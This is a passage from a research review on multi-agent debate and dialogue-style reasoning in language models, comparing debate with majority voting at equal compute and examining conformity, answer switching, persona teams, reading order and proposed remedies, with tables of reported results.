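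These results weaken the idea that models discover conversation on their own because it helps them find right answers. They don't rule out a benefit from checking and changing approach, since a model can do both without writing "wait", as the Countdown example shows. Kou and colleagues also found that labels from an AI judge could show the opposite trend from human labels in how often models revised their reasoning. Any study that relies on AI labels therefore calls for caution, though Kim and colleagues did compare theirs with human ratings.

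The word "wait" does not reliably show that a model is still deciding. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined three models on three benchmarks and compared the text before and after the point at which the answer was settled. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point, so some of what looks like debate occurs once the answer is already settled.

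### DialogueReason

For *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to reason in dialogue. They start from the view that QwQ-32B's working is a monologue, and they treat its repeated "Wait..." as a sign of wandering attention. Kim and colleagues present the same model as a strong example of internal conversation, a disagreement that depends largely on what one counts as a speaker.

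Their test, Compound-QA, puts several unrelated questions into one prompt. QwQ-32B answered each set 16 times, and its accuracy fell as the number of questions grew:

| Benchmark | One question at a time | Five together | Ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 97.6% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 74.4% | 47.7% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 65.9% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

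In some responses the model jumped between questions without finishing any. In others it answered only the first, or tried to reuse the first question's method on the rest.

Shu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B and a Qwen base model reason as a set of agents interacting in a described setting. They report that dialogue was more accurate than monologue on the more complex compound questions, which is a narrower result than an advantage on questions in general. On AIME, QwQ-32B wrote about as much for ten questions together as for one alone, which left roughly a tenth of the working for each. Dialogue may help by giving each question its own space and attempt. If so, telling the model to solve the questions one at a time under separate headings might achieve much of the same benefit, and would be a natural baseline.

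### Prompted roles in a reasoning model

Prompting an ordinary model to create a panel of experts may help partly because the model then writes questions, objections and second attempts that it would otherwise have left out. A reasoning model already writes many of these, so the same prompt should help it less. None of these studies tested this prediction directly by giving the same panel prompt to a reasoning model and a related ordinary model.

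Prompted roles may be worth testing on reasoning models with matched token budgets, because a small gain can require many more tokens. In an early result from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate among ten separate copies of a small reasoning model raised accuracy from 85% to 90% but used 14.6 times as many tokens as one copy working alone.

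## Copies of a model debating questions with known answers

When several copies of a model debate questions with known answers, researchers can compare the group's accuracy with that of a vote using the same amount of compute. By late 2026, such comparisons had given fairly clear results for small models, but there was much less evidence about the strongest ones.

### Two designs from 2023

The standard design comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It has no critic, judge or personas, and every copy does the same job:

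1. Each copy receives the question and answers it alone.
2. A program shows each copy the full answers of all the others and asks it to use them as additional information in a new answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues reported clear gains from debate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. According to Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, the original experiments compared three copies debating over two rounds with single models. The gains could therefore have come from the extra answers. In 2024 Huang and colleagues compared the same set-up with a vote over an equal number of answers on school mathematics problems, and debate did no better than the vote.

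In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had two copies of a model argue "tit for tat" before a judge. They had found that a model reflecting on its own answer rarely produces a new approach once it is confident, even if the answer is wrong. AgentScope's *Multi-Agent Debate* is a guide to a software version of the method, in which the debaters speak in a fixed order, each with the debate so far in its context, and a moderator decides in every round whether the correct answer has emerged.

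A poster by Liang and colleagues illustrates the difference between self-reflection and debate with a puzzle about one circle rolling around another. A model reflecting on its own answer reviews its use of the circumference formula, which gives three turns, and approves it. A debater objects that the trip around the other circle adds one more turn, making four. Liang and colleagues found that debate worked well only with a modest level of opposition and a judge that could end it early. They also warned that the judge might be unfair when the debaters were different models.

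### Debate against a vote

In a debate in the style of Du and colleagues, the copies answer independently before they read each other's answers, so a vote on those opening answers can serve as a baseline. Choi and colleagues (2025), whose results Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, compared this vote with the result after the discussion, using five copies and two rounds on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. Roughly half of the gap between the vote and the debate came from one small Qwen model, which fell from 99% to 76% on arithmetic. The debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations and did worse in seven.

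The broadest test is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran 23 open models from eleven families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Three copies debated for three rounds, counting the opening answers as the first round, which makes nine answers in all. The baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each set had 100 questions, and the figures are averages over the 23 models:

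| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on the three sets where the models had room to improve. The vote matched debate on two of these sets and beat it by 2.3 points on the third. The copies wrote about the same number of tokens under both methods, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the copies had to read one another's answers. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

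Individual models varied more than the averages suggest. On school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 55% with debate and 40% with the vote, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 78% with debate and 85% with the vote. Each score is based on 100 questions, so some of this variation is luck.

In a fifth task, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and a panel of other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the panel could check, 54.6% were correct in single biographies, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% across nine independent biographies. The last figure pools the claims from all nine texts, so a user who wanted one biography would still have to choose one or combine them.

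Debate corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Individual copies switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. But a vote over more independent answers also removes many mistakes, without the copies having to read each other's answers.

Nearly all the benefit of debate comes from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams, each with three different models. A vote on the opening answers scored 84.6%. The score rose to 87.2% after the models read one another's answers once, and stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over three more exchanges. On the commonsense questions, the score fell from 81.0% after the first exchange to 78.6% after the fourth. Wunderlich and colleagues also got their best debate results with two rounds, which means a single exchange.

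### Two technical errors that looked like results

Ferreira and colleagues nearly overstated how far debate fell behind the vote. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one run, and five reasoning models wrote such long responses that their debate transcripts reached that limit. The models then returned empty final answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before the researchers reran the affected debates with a higher limit, and by 0.1 points afterward. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the rerun raised one Qwen model's debate score from 24% to 82%.

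Another error favoured debate. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking per answer. This often cut off the independent answers before they reached a conclusion, but copies in the later rounds of a debate could finish quickly by building on what they had read. Under this limit, debate seemed to be 3.2 points ahead of the vote on the same science questions, although the lead was within the margin of error. With a limit of 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

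Either error could easily have been mistaken for a finding about debate. Published comparisons that don't report empty or cut-off answers are hard to trust, especially when they involve reasoning models.

### Teams with more variety

If identical copies share too many errors, different personas or different models might make debate more useful. To test personas, Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 outlandish ones, including a pirate captain, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each debating model, they picked the team whose descriptions differed most in the model's internal representation. Debates between these personas scored lower than ordinary debates on every task, as the last column of the table shows.

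Teams of three nearly identical personas did even worse than teams that mixed personas such as a pirate and a Zen master. Compared with debate without personas, they lost 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic subjects and 7.3 on common sense. The personas themselves therefore seem to have caused the loss, rather than any difficulty that different personas had in following each other's arguments, and variety slightly reduced it. The length of the descriptions explained very little.

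The effect was also erratic. In arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B fell from 96% in ordinary debate to 54% with personas, while Phi-4 rose from 66% to 93%. None of the personas suited the questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about a team of, say, an accountant and a statistician.

For teams of different models, the fair baseline is a vote among the same models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three and compared a three-round debate with a vote over nine answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy and the vote 89.4%. A second sample of problems gave almost the same gap. Debate beat the vote by 0.4 points when all three models were strong. It was furthest behind, by 2.9 points, in teams of one middling and two weak models.

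Other teams consisted of two models plus a second copy of one of them, or of five members drawn from four models. Across all 20 combinations of team type and task, debate significantly outperformed the vote in one. In that case, teams of five with a second copy of their weakest member beat the vote by 2.8 points on academic subjects. One such result in 20 could be chance.

Mixing models was still worthwhile. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for a vote among the same models. A user with several small models can therefore benefit from pooling their answers without having them debate.

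### Revising without reading the others

Debate also lets copies revise their answers, which a vote over fresh answers does not. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested revision with and without debate. In every condition, ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy saw shortened answers from the other nine. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems.

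The mathematics set, GSM-Hard, consists of school problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard has exam questions in subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated texts | Tokens per problem, debate / self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 / 5,396 |
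| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 / 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows and used only about 30% to 45% of the tokens, though the differences for Llama are small enough to be noise. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's accuracy more than doubled with debate (first two columns), but it rose just as much when the copies never read one another's answers, so the gain came from revising and voting.

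Surprisingly, Qwen and Ministral debaters both did worse when they read relevant answers than when they read reasoning about unrelated problems. One reason is that copies often adopt the majority's answer (see the next section). Bertalanič and Fortuna also point out that the unrelated reasoning was coherent and may have prompted the models to take useful steps.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. When the program replaced every message with an answer to some other question, they still scored 55.0%. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. Given the margin of error, debate could have an advantage of at most 3.5 points at an equal token budget.

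### A result in favour of conversation

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, with a larger model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and tried many settings of several methods, at up to about 20 times the cost of one answer. The best setting of each scored as follows:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with written-out working | – | 64.3% |
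| Vote over independent answers | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 copies, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In mixture-of-agents, several copies first answer the question independently. In the next layer, each copy reads all of those answers and writes a combined one. Each further layer does the same with the previous layer's answers, and a last copy writes the final answer. All the copies here were Llama 3.1 70B, although the name suggests a mixture of different models. Unlike debaters, the copies don't read the whole earlier exchange, so adding layers doesn't give each one more to read.

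With comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than the vote, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. The vote had stopped improving at about ten answers, so a few more answers would probably not have closed the gap. Wunderlich and colleagues report that multi-agent methods were also more efficient on a second benchmark and with the 8B version of the model.

Still, a lead of 1.3 points could be due to chance. A score on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of almost three points, though the margin for a difference on the same questions is usually narrower. The researchers also picked each method's best setting after seeing the scores. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary and voting has only one, so they had more chances of a lucky result. The lead for mixture-of-agents is harder to dismiss, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on the same benchmark, it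 scored 7.2 points below a vote with an equal token budget. That test used the 8B model and only two layers.

Part of the difference may arise because Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time instead of counting tokens. A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so reading a token takes less time than writing one. Ferreira and colleagues' figures show the same effect, with debate using 3.4 times as many tokens but taking only 1.6 times as long. Someone who pays by the token and someone who runs a model on their own hardware could reasonably disagree about whether the same debate is worth running.

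### Why the studies disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Wunderlich and colleagues, and attributed much of the disagreement to the baseline. Eight of the nine, all except Wunderlich's, compared multi-agent systems with a vote or with a single model under a shared limit on some resource. In all eight, the multi-agent systems scored lower on average, by 0.7 to 7.3 points.

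The choice of baseline can determine whether the same system appears better or worse than the alternatives. An automatically designed multi-agent system from Ke and colleagues beat their own baselines by an average of 8.9 points, but trailed the baseline in a later audit by 2.4 points.

The result also depends on the thinking budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi broke down the equal-budget results of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* for debate and for a design in which each step builds on the last. With only 100 thinking tokens, these designs were 7.7 points ahead of the single model. With 500 they were 1.2 points behind, and with 1,000 to 10,000 they were between 2.3 and 3.5 points behind. At 100 tokens the reasoning on both sides broke off early, so the one clear win for several agents is weak evidence about normal use.

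In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) give a theoretical reason for debate to lose under a fixed token budget. In their basic model, each message that a copy reads leaves it fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Suppose a copy may use 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 200, and each of two other copies sends a message of 400. A debater then has 1,000 tokens left for reasoning, while an independent copy has 1,800. If extra reasoning never lowers accuracy, the independent copies do at least as well unless the messages raise the limit of what the model can solve by enough to make up for the lost reasoning. The assumption about extra reasoning is the weak point, since a vote over independent answers may stop improving well before the budget runs out, as it did for Wunderlich and colleagues.

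The task is another source of disagreement, especially when one side has better tools. On the SMFR benchmark, GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote over five answers, and automatically designed teams of GPT-5 agents scored between 20.2% and 63.0%. A system with tools that people had built for the task scored 96.5%. The tools are a likelier cause of that last score than the use of multiple agents, though a paper could credit the agents.

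Debate should be most likely to help when each copy has different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 artificial problems, each a choice among four candidates. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, and a vote using nearly the same number of tokens did so 1.0% of the time. But debaters scored 24.8% when the messages they read were about other problems, although they used more tokens. Debate's lead over the vote therefore does not show that the content of the messages helped. Guessing would have scored 25%, and a single copy that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens. The copies' opening messages mentioned about 63% of their private criteria, but every copy mentioned all of its own in only 6% of problems.

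These explanations overlap because each of the nine studies had its own models, tasks and kind of baseline. The studies therefore can't show how much of the disagreement each explanation accounts for.

### Predicting which questions gain

Even if debate doesn't help on average, it might be worth using on selected questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The 300 main questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires several linked facts. Each model tried every question in three ways: a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two copies with a moderator. All three methods were limited to 960 written tokens, but the debate used far more tokens than the vote.

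Llama scored 39.7% with one answer, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. The methods often succeeded on different questions, so always choosing one that worked, when there was one, would have scored 57.7%. Ministral's best single method was the vote, at 49.0%, and choosing the same way would have scored 62.7%. These ceilings overstate what a real selection rule could achieve, because even three tries by the same method would succeed on somewhat different questions by luck.

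The most useful signal was whether the three votes agreed. The table shows how many wrong votes the debate put right and how many right votes it spoiled:

| The three votes | Llama: questions | Put right / spoiled | Ministral: questions | Put right / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 / 18 | 98 | 5 / 8 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 / 17 | 109 | 8 / 16 |
| All different | 74 | 16 / 2 | 93 | 14 / 9 |

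When all three votes differed, voting was right only 16% of the time for Llama and 19% for Ministral, so debate had few correct answers to overturn, and it helped on these questions. A rule that used debate only on them scored 1.3 points above the best fixed method for Llama and 1.7 points above it for Ministral, though both gains are within the margin of error. More complex rules that also used the length of the question and its supporting text did no better.

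The limitation is that many of the answers debate could correct look reliable beforehand. For Llama, at least two votes agreed in 31 of the 47 cases that debate corrected. Hu and colleagues describe this 66% as unanimous votes, but the figures in their table add up to that only if two-to-one splits are included. They also had Llama criticise its unanimous answers, hoping it would abandon the wrong ones. It changed its answer in all 127 cases, possibly because the prompt demanded a reason why the answer might be wrong.

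Question difficulty is another possible guide to when to use debate. Wunderlich and colleagues measured it by having Llama 3.1 70B answer each question 20 times. Using 15 to 20 times the computation of a single answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones. These gains are averages over all their methods, including voting, so they show which questions benefit most from more computation, but not whether to use it for debate. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate had no advantage on harder questions, and voting scored two points higher on MMLU-Pro.

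### Stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The two largest models in the accuracy tests of plain debate had 70 billion and 109 billion parameters. Small models need little enough computing power to be run thousands of times, and they still make mistakes on standard tests, which leaves debate room to improve their accuracy.

More capable models may handle role-play better. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, personas hurt stronger models less. With the largest model, Llama-4-Scout, the persona teams beat the vote by 87% to 83% on academic subjects and by 91% to 89% on common sense, though this was only one model on 200 questions. However, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reported that adding agents lowers performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for such a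 threshold in the nine studies and did not find one.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested the newest models in these studies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in groups of two or three. The 50 questions asked for opinions on political and social issues, so the experiment measured how often debaters changed their answers rather than how accurate they were. Across groups of identical models, different GPT-5.6 models and models from different companies, debaters ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. If these models are equally steady on factual questions, debate among them will seldom change a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

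## How answers change when copies read one another

A debate can leave a group's score unchanged even when many copies change their answers, because some changes correct mistakes and others create them. A copy may switch because another copy's reasoning exposed an error. It may also conform, adopting an answer only because others gave it. The balance between corrections and new mistakes explains much of why debate so often fails to beat a vote.

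### A model of belief during debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a mathematical model to describe what happens between rounds. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The copy's belief in the right answer is its chance of giving that answer. Each time the copy reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

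Suppose a copy has a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the only wrong one, so its belief is 0.6. It reads two other copies, each of which is right with probability 0.6. On average it reads 1.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones, so the expected weights become 7.2 and 4.8. Since 7.2 / 12 = 0.6, the expected belief has not moved. In any single debate, though, it does move:

| The two answers it reads | Chance | New weights, right and wrong | New belief |
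|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 8 and 4 | 66.7% |
| One right, one wrong | 48% | 7 and 5 | 58.3% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 6 and 6 | 50.0% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 60%. Further rounds don't change the expected belief either. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value.

A vote after the discussion is slightly less accurate in this model than a vote before it. If three such copies each count all three first answers, including their own, and then answer again, the majority is right 64.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a vote on the first answers. The copies have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

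### What the model assumes

The result holds only if the copies that each copy reads have, on average, the same belief as it does. This is true of identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours in a ring, or when the group contains different models. In the example, the expected belief would rise to 63.3% if the two others were right 80% of the time, and fall to 56.7% if they were right 40% of the time. Choi and colleagues show that the average over a mixed group can still stay constant, with the weaker members gaining as much as the stronger ones lose, provided that everyone reads everyone and all start with the same total weight.

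A more important assumption is that right and wrong answers add the same weight. The copies in the model count answers and ignore arguments, so the theorem shows what would follow if arguments were useless, not that they are. If a right answer added 1.5 to its weight and a wrong one added 1, the expected belief in the example would rise to 61.7%. If the two numbers were swapped, it would fall to 58.3%.

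Debate raises the share of copies with the right answer only when more copies switch to it than away from it. If *p* is the share that starts out right, *c* is the chance that a wrong copy switches to the right answer, and *s* is the chance that a right copy switches to a wrong one, then (1 − *p*) × *c* must be larger than *p* × *s*. For example, when 70% of copies start out right and a tenth of those switch to a wrong answer, the group loses 7 percentage points, so more than 23% of the wrong copies must switch to the right answer for the group to improve. If *s* stays the same, the required percentage rises with *p*.

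### Average accuracy from round to round

To test the model, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds and described the results as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, that description fits four of the seven test sets, where accuracy changed by about one point or less between the first round and the fifth. Accuracy fell by about 4.5 points on arithmetic and on school mathematics, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

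These figures also start after the first exchange, when the largest changes had already happened. Single answers from the same model were right 81.4% of the time on arithmetic, while the debating copies averaged 54.0% after one exchange. On school mathematics, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Llama-3.1-8B lost roughly nine points on each set. Reading other copies' answers clearly lowered accuracy on these tasks, which the counting model doesn't predict.

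A narrower test fit the theory better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before the round. In six comparisons, the difference was at most 2.3 points.

### Switches between right and wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) counted how often models switched between right and wrong answers during debate. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups were three copies of one model, and others were mixed. The models in each group answered questions independently, then debated for two rounds. Overall, they changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

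The group's vote was less accurate after the debate than before it in 21 of 30 combinations of group and task. On common-sense questions, all ten groups got worse, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. The largest loss was on academic subjects, where the group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The group of three GPT-4o-mini copies hardly changed on any task, and the group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on academic subjects. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

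In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, corrections outnumbered new mistakes, so the direction is not a fixed property of debate.

Wynn and colleagues found that a copy was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other copy shared it, and less likely to as more of the others agreed. They interpret this as social influence, which is probably part of the explanation. But a copy tends to be alone with the right answer on hard questions, where it may have been right by luck and might have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway. A control group that answered again without reading the other copies' answers would separate these two explanations.

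Copies are sometimes right to follow the majority. Suppose three copies choose independently between two answers and each is right 60% of the time. When two of them disagree with the third, the two are right in 60% of cases, so the third should switch. Switching in this case gives the same result as a majority vote. Conformity becomes harmful when the copies share an error, because the majority is then less reliable than its size suggests, and a minority copy that has found the error gives up its answer before anyone counts the votes.

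### Agreeable and stubborn copies

Stubborn copies might debate better if conformity is the problem. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The paper first reports results without special instructions, for questions on which the copies initially disagreed and at least one was right. After five rounds, two copies of the same model had failed to agree on the right answer in about 62% of these cases on MMLU-Pro and 82% to 86% on common-sense questions. With three copies, the failure rates were 32% to 37% and 43% to 49%, respectively. Continued disagreement also counts as a failure, so not every failure involves a copy giving in.

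GPT-5-mini then rated how much each copy echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. In the common-sense debates, this rating correlated very strongly (0.90) with how often copies abandoned correct answers. But the two measures overlap, because the rating instructions list changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of excessive agreement.

Better evidence comes from changing the copies' behaviour. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony before accuracy, and tried every pairing. These are the results on common-sense questions:

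| Pair | Worst pairing | No special prompt | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 82.0% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 79.0% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

Among the Qwen pairs, the one with two peacemakers did worst, so extreme agreeableness does some harm. But the best of 45 pairings beat the ordinary prompt by only about a quarter of a point, which could easily be luck. Even the best mixed pair scored below a single Qwen, at 85.5%. Prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the gap between the best and worst pairings reached 5.9 points.

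Yao and colleagues recommend combining a peacemaker with a troublemaker, but in the mixed Qwen and Llama pairs, two troublemakers did best on common sense. A general instruction to be stubborn makes a copy hold on to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it lowers both *c* and *s* in the earlier condition.

### Stated agreement and held answers

Copies' statements of agreement can be a poor guide to whether they change their answers. Qian recorded the two separately in debates on opinion questions. When debaters were told to seek common ground, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the other debater, compared with only 10% to 19% when they were told to test each position hard. Yet in two-member debates, debaters changed their chosen option in only about 5% of turns.

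Qian also secretly told one member of a pair to oppose whatever the other had just argued. The share of recipients who replied with mild disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share who switched options rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. An assigned opponent can evidently make a transcript more argumentative with little effect on the answers.

Another test separated the effect of an argument from the effect of reading more text. Qian showed two open models either the other debater's actual argument or neutral filler of about the same length, then had them rate their earlier position from 1 to 7. When both sides were disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's ratings hardly differed. So an argument can weaken a model's support for its earlier reasoning without changing its choice.

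One reason may be that a copy is influenced by its own earlier answer. Qwen gave an average probability of 46% to the option it later held when its context contained only the question, and 93% when the context also included its stated position. The model by Choi and colleagues gives a copy's own answer the same weight as any other copy's, but here a copy's own answer seems to have far more weight.

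### The order in which a copy reads the answers

The position of an answer in a copy's context can also affect the outcome. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran debates among ten copies that all wrote at the same time. The only order was the one in which a program listed the previous answers for each copy to read.

In the arrangement called "Truth Last", the program used the answer key to put right answers at the end of the list. Zhang and colleagues also tested a substitute that needs no key and puts the answers with the most agreement last. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles after one exchange was:

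| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Right answers last | Most-shared answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 70.4% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

"Truth Last", which puts the correct answers at the end of the list, raised accuracy by up to 24.4 points on a set of geometry questions. But anyone who can order the answers this way already knows which are right and doesn't need a debate. The order also gives the copies information from the answer key. The gains therefore measure how strongly position sways the models, rather than an improvement a user could obtain.

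Wrong answers benefit from appearing late just as readily as right ones. On three selected questions, Zhang and colleagues started with 40 right answers and added wrong ones after them. About 20 wrong answers shifted the result by 50%, although right answers still outnumbered them two to one. This suggests that the copies were not weighing arguments, or even counting answers accurately.

Randomizing the order did not improve accuracy over a fixed order, as expected when the fixed order is unrelated to who is right. Order matters more when it depends on roles. If the critic's text always comes last, the critic may be influential because of its position rather than its criticism. Swapping the order would be an easy way to check.

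The usable substitute scored one to four points higher than ordinary debate in most cases, and nine or more points higher in a few. It gives the majority answer extra influence, so it strengthens conformity and relies on the majority being right. For two of the four models in the table, it still scored below a simple vote.

### Remedies for conformity

Wynn and colleagues tried to make the copies put correctness first. Their rewritten prompts promised a reward for each right answer and told the copies to maximise it. The number of switches from right to wrong answers did not fall noticeably, and in many cases it rose.

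Choi and colleagues tried to protect right answers by changing the procedure. In an idealised version, a copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, accuracy averaged 82.9% over the seven sets, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. This version needs the answer key too, and it would raise accuracy even if the discussion were worthless, because each copy can guess repeatedly and keep any lucky guess.

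Two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, a copy adopts the majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers again. Both were more accurate than ordinary debate, mostly because they undid its losses on arithmetic, but neither was as accurate on average as a vote without debate.

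Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, went further and trained a system to decide which of the others' answers each copy reads. After each round, a text-comparison program measures how similar the copies' conclusions and reasoning are. One small network uses these measurements to choose the answers each copy will read, and a second sets how random the copy's next answer will be. The language models' weights stay the same. Training rewards the networks when the group's final answer is right, so it requires questions with known answers.

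The table compares the practical remedies with ordinary debate and with voting. Voting uses five answers in the first two rows and 16 in the others.

| Remedy | Model and tests | Ordinary debate | With remedy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answers that match the majority | Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets | 70.8% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Sometimes adopt the majority answer | Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
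| Trained choice of whom to read | Qwen3-8B, four mathematics sets | 65.3% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| Trained choice of whom to read | Qwen3-8B, four question-answering sets | 65.5% | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Trained choice of whom to read | GPT-4o-mini, four mathematics sets | 56.9% | 65.1% | 59.7% |
| Trained choice of whom to read | GPT-4o-mini, four question-answering sets | 69.6% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

The trained system is the only one of these remedies that clearly beats a vote, and it used no more tokens on average. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it used 10,900 tokens per question, while ordinary debate used 33,500 and the vote 23,700. Wu and colleagues trained the mathematics version only on ordinary school problems, where it did no better than the best alternative, at 94.0%. Its largest gain over ordinary debate, from 61.5% to 73.5%, was on a version of such problems with unusually large numbers.

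These gains may not come only from reduced conformity. The system also changes how randomly the copies answer, and the vote it was compared with had no equivalent training. A fairer comparison would be a vote over independent answers with tuned randomness. Selective reading still seems to contribute, because removing the network that chooses which copies to read caused the largest loss of accuracy, and blocking all reading also gave worse results than the full system.

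Wu and colleagues report similar gains over ordinary debate for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose averages rose by 6.6 to 13.3 points. Most of those tests had 100 questions, and none included a vote.

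## A critic that reviews a draft

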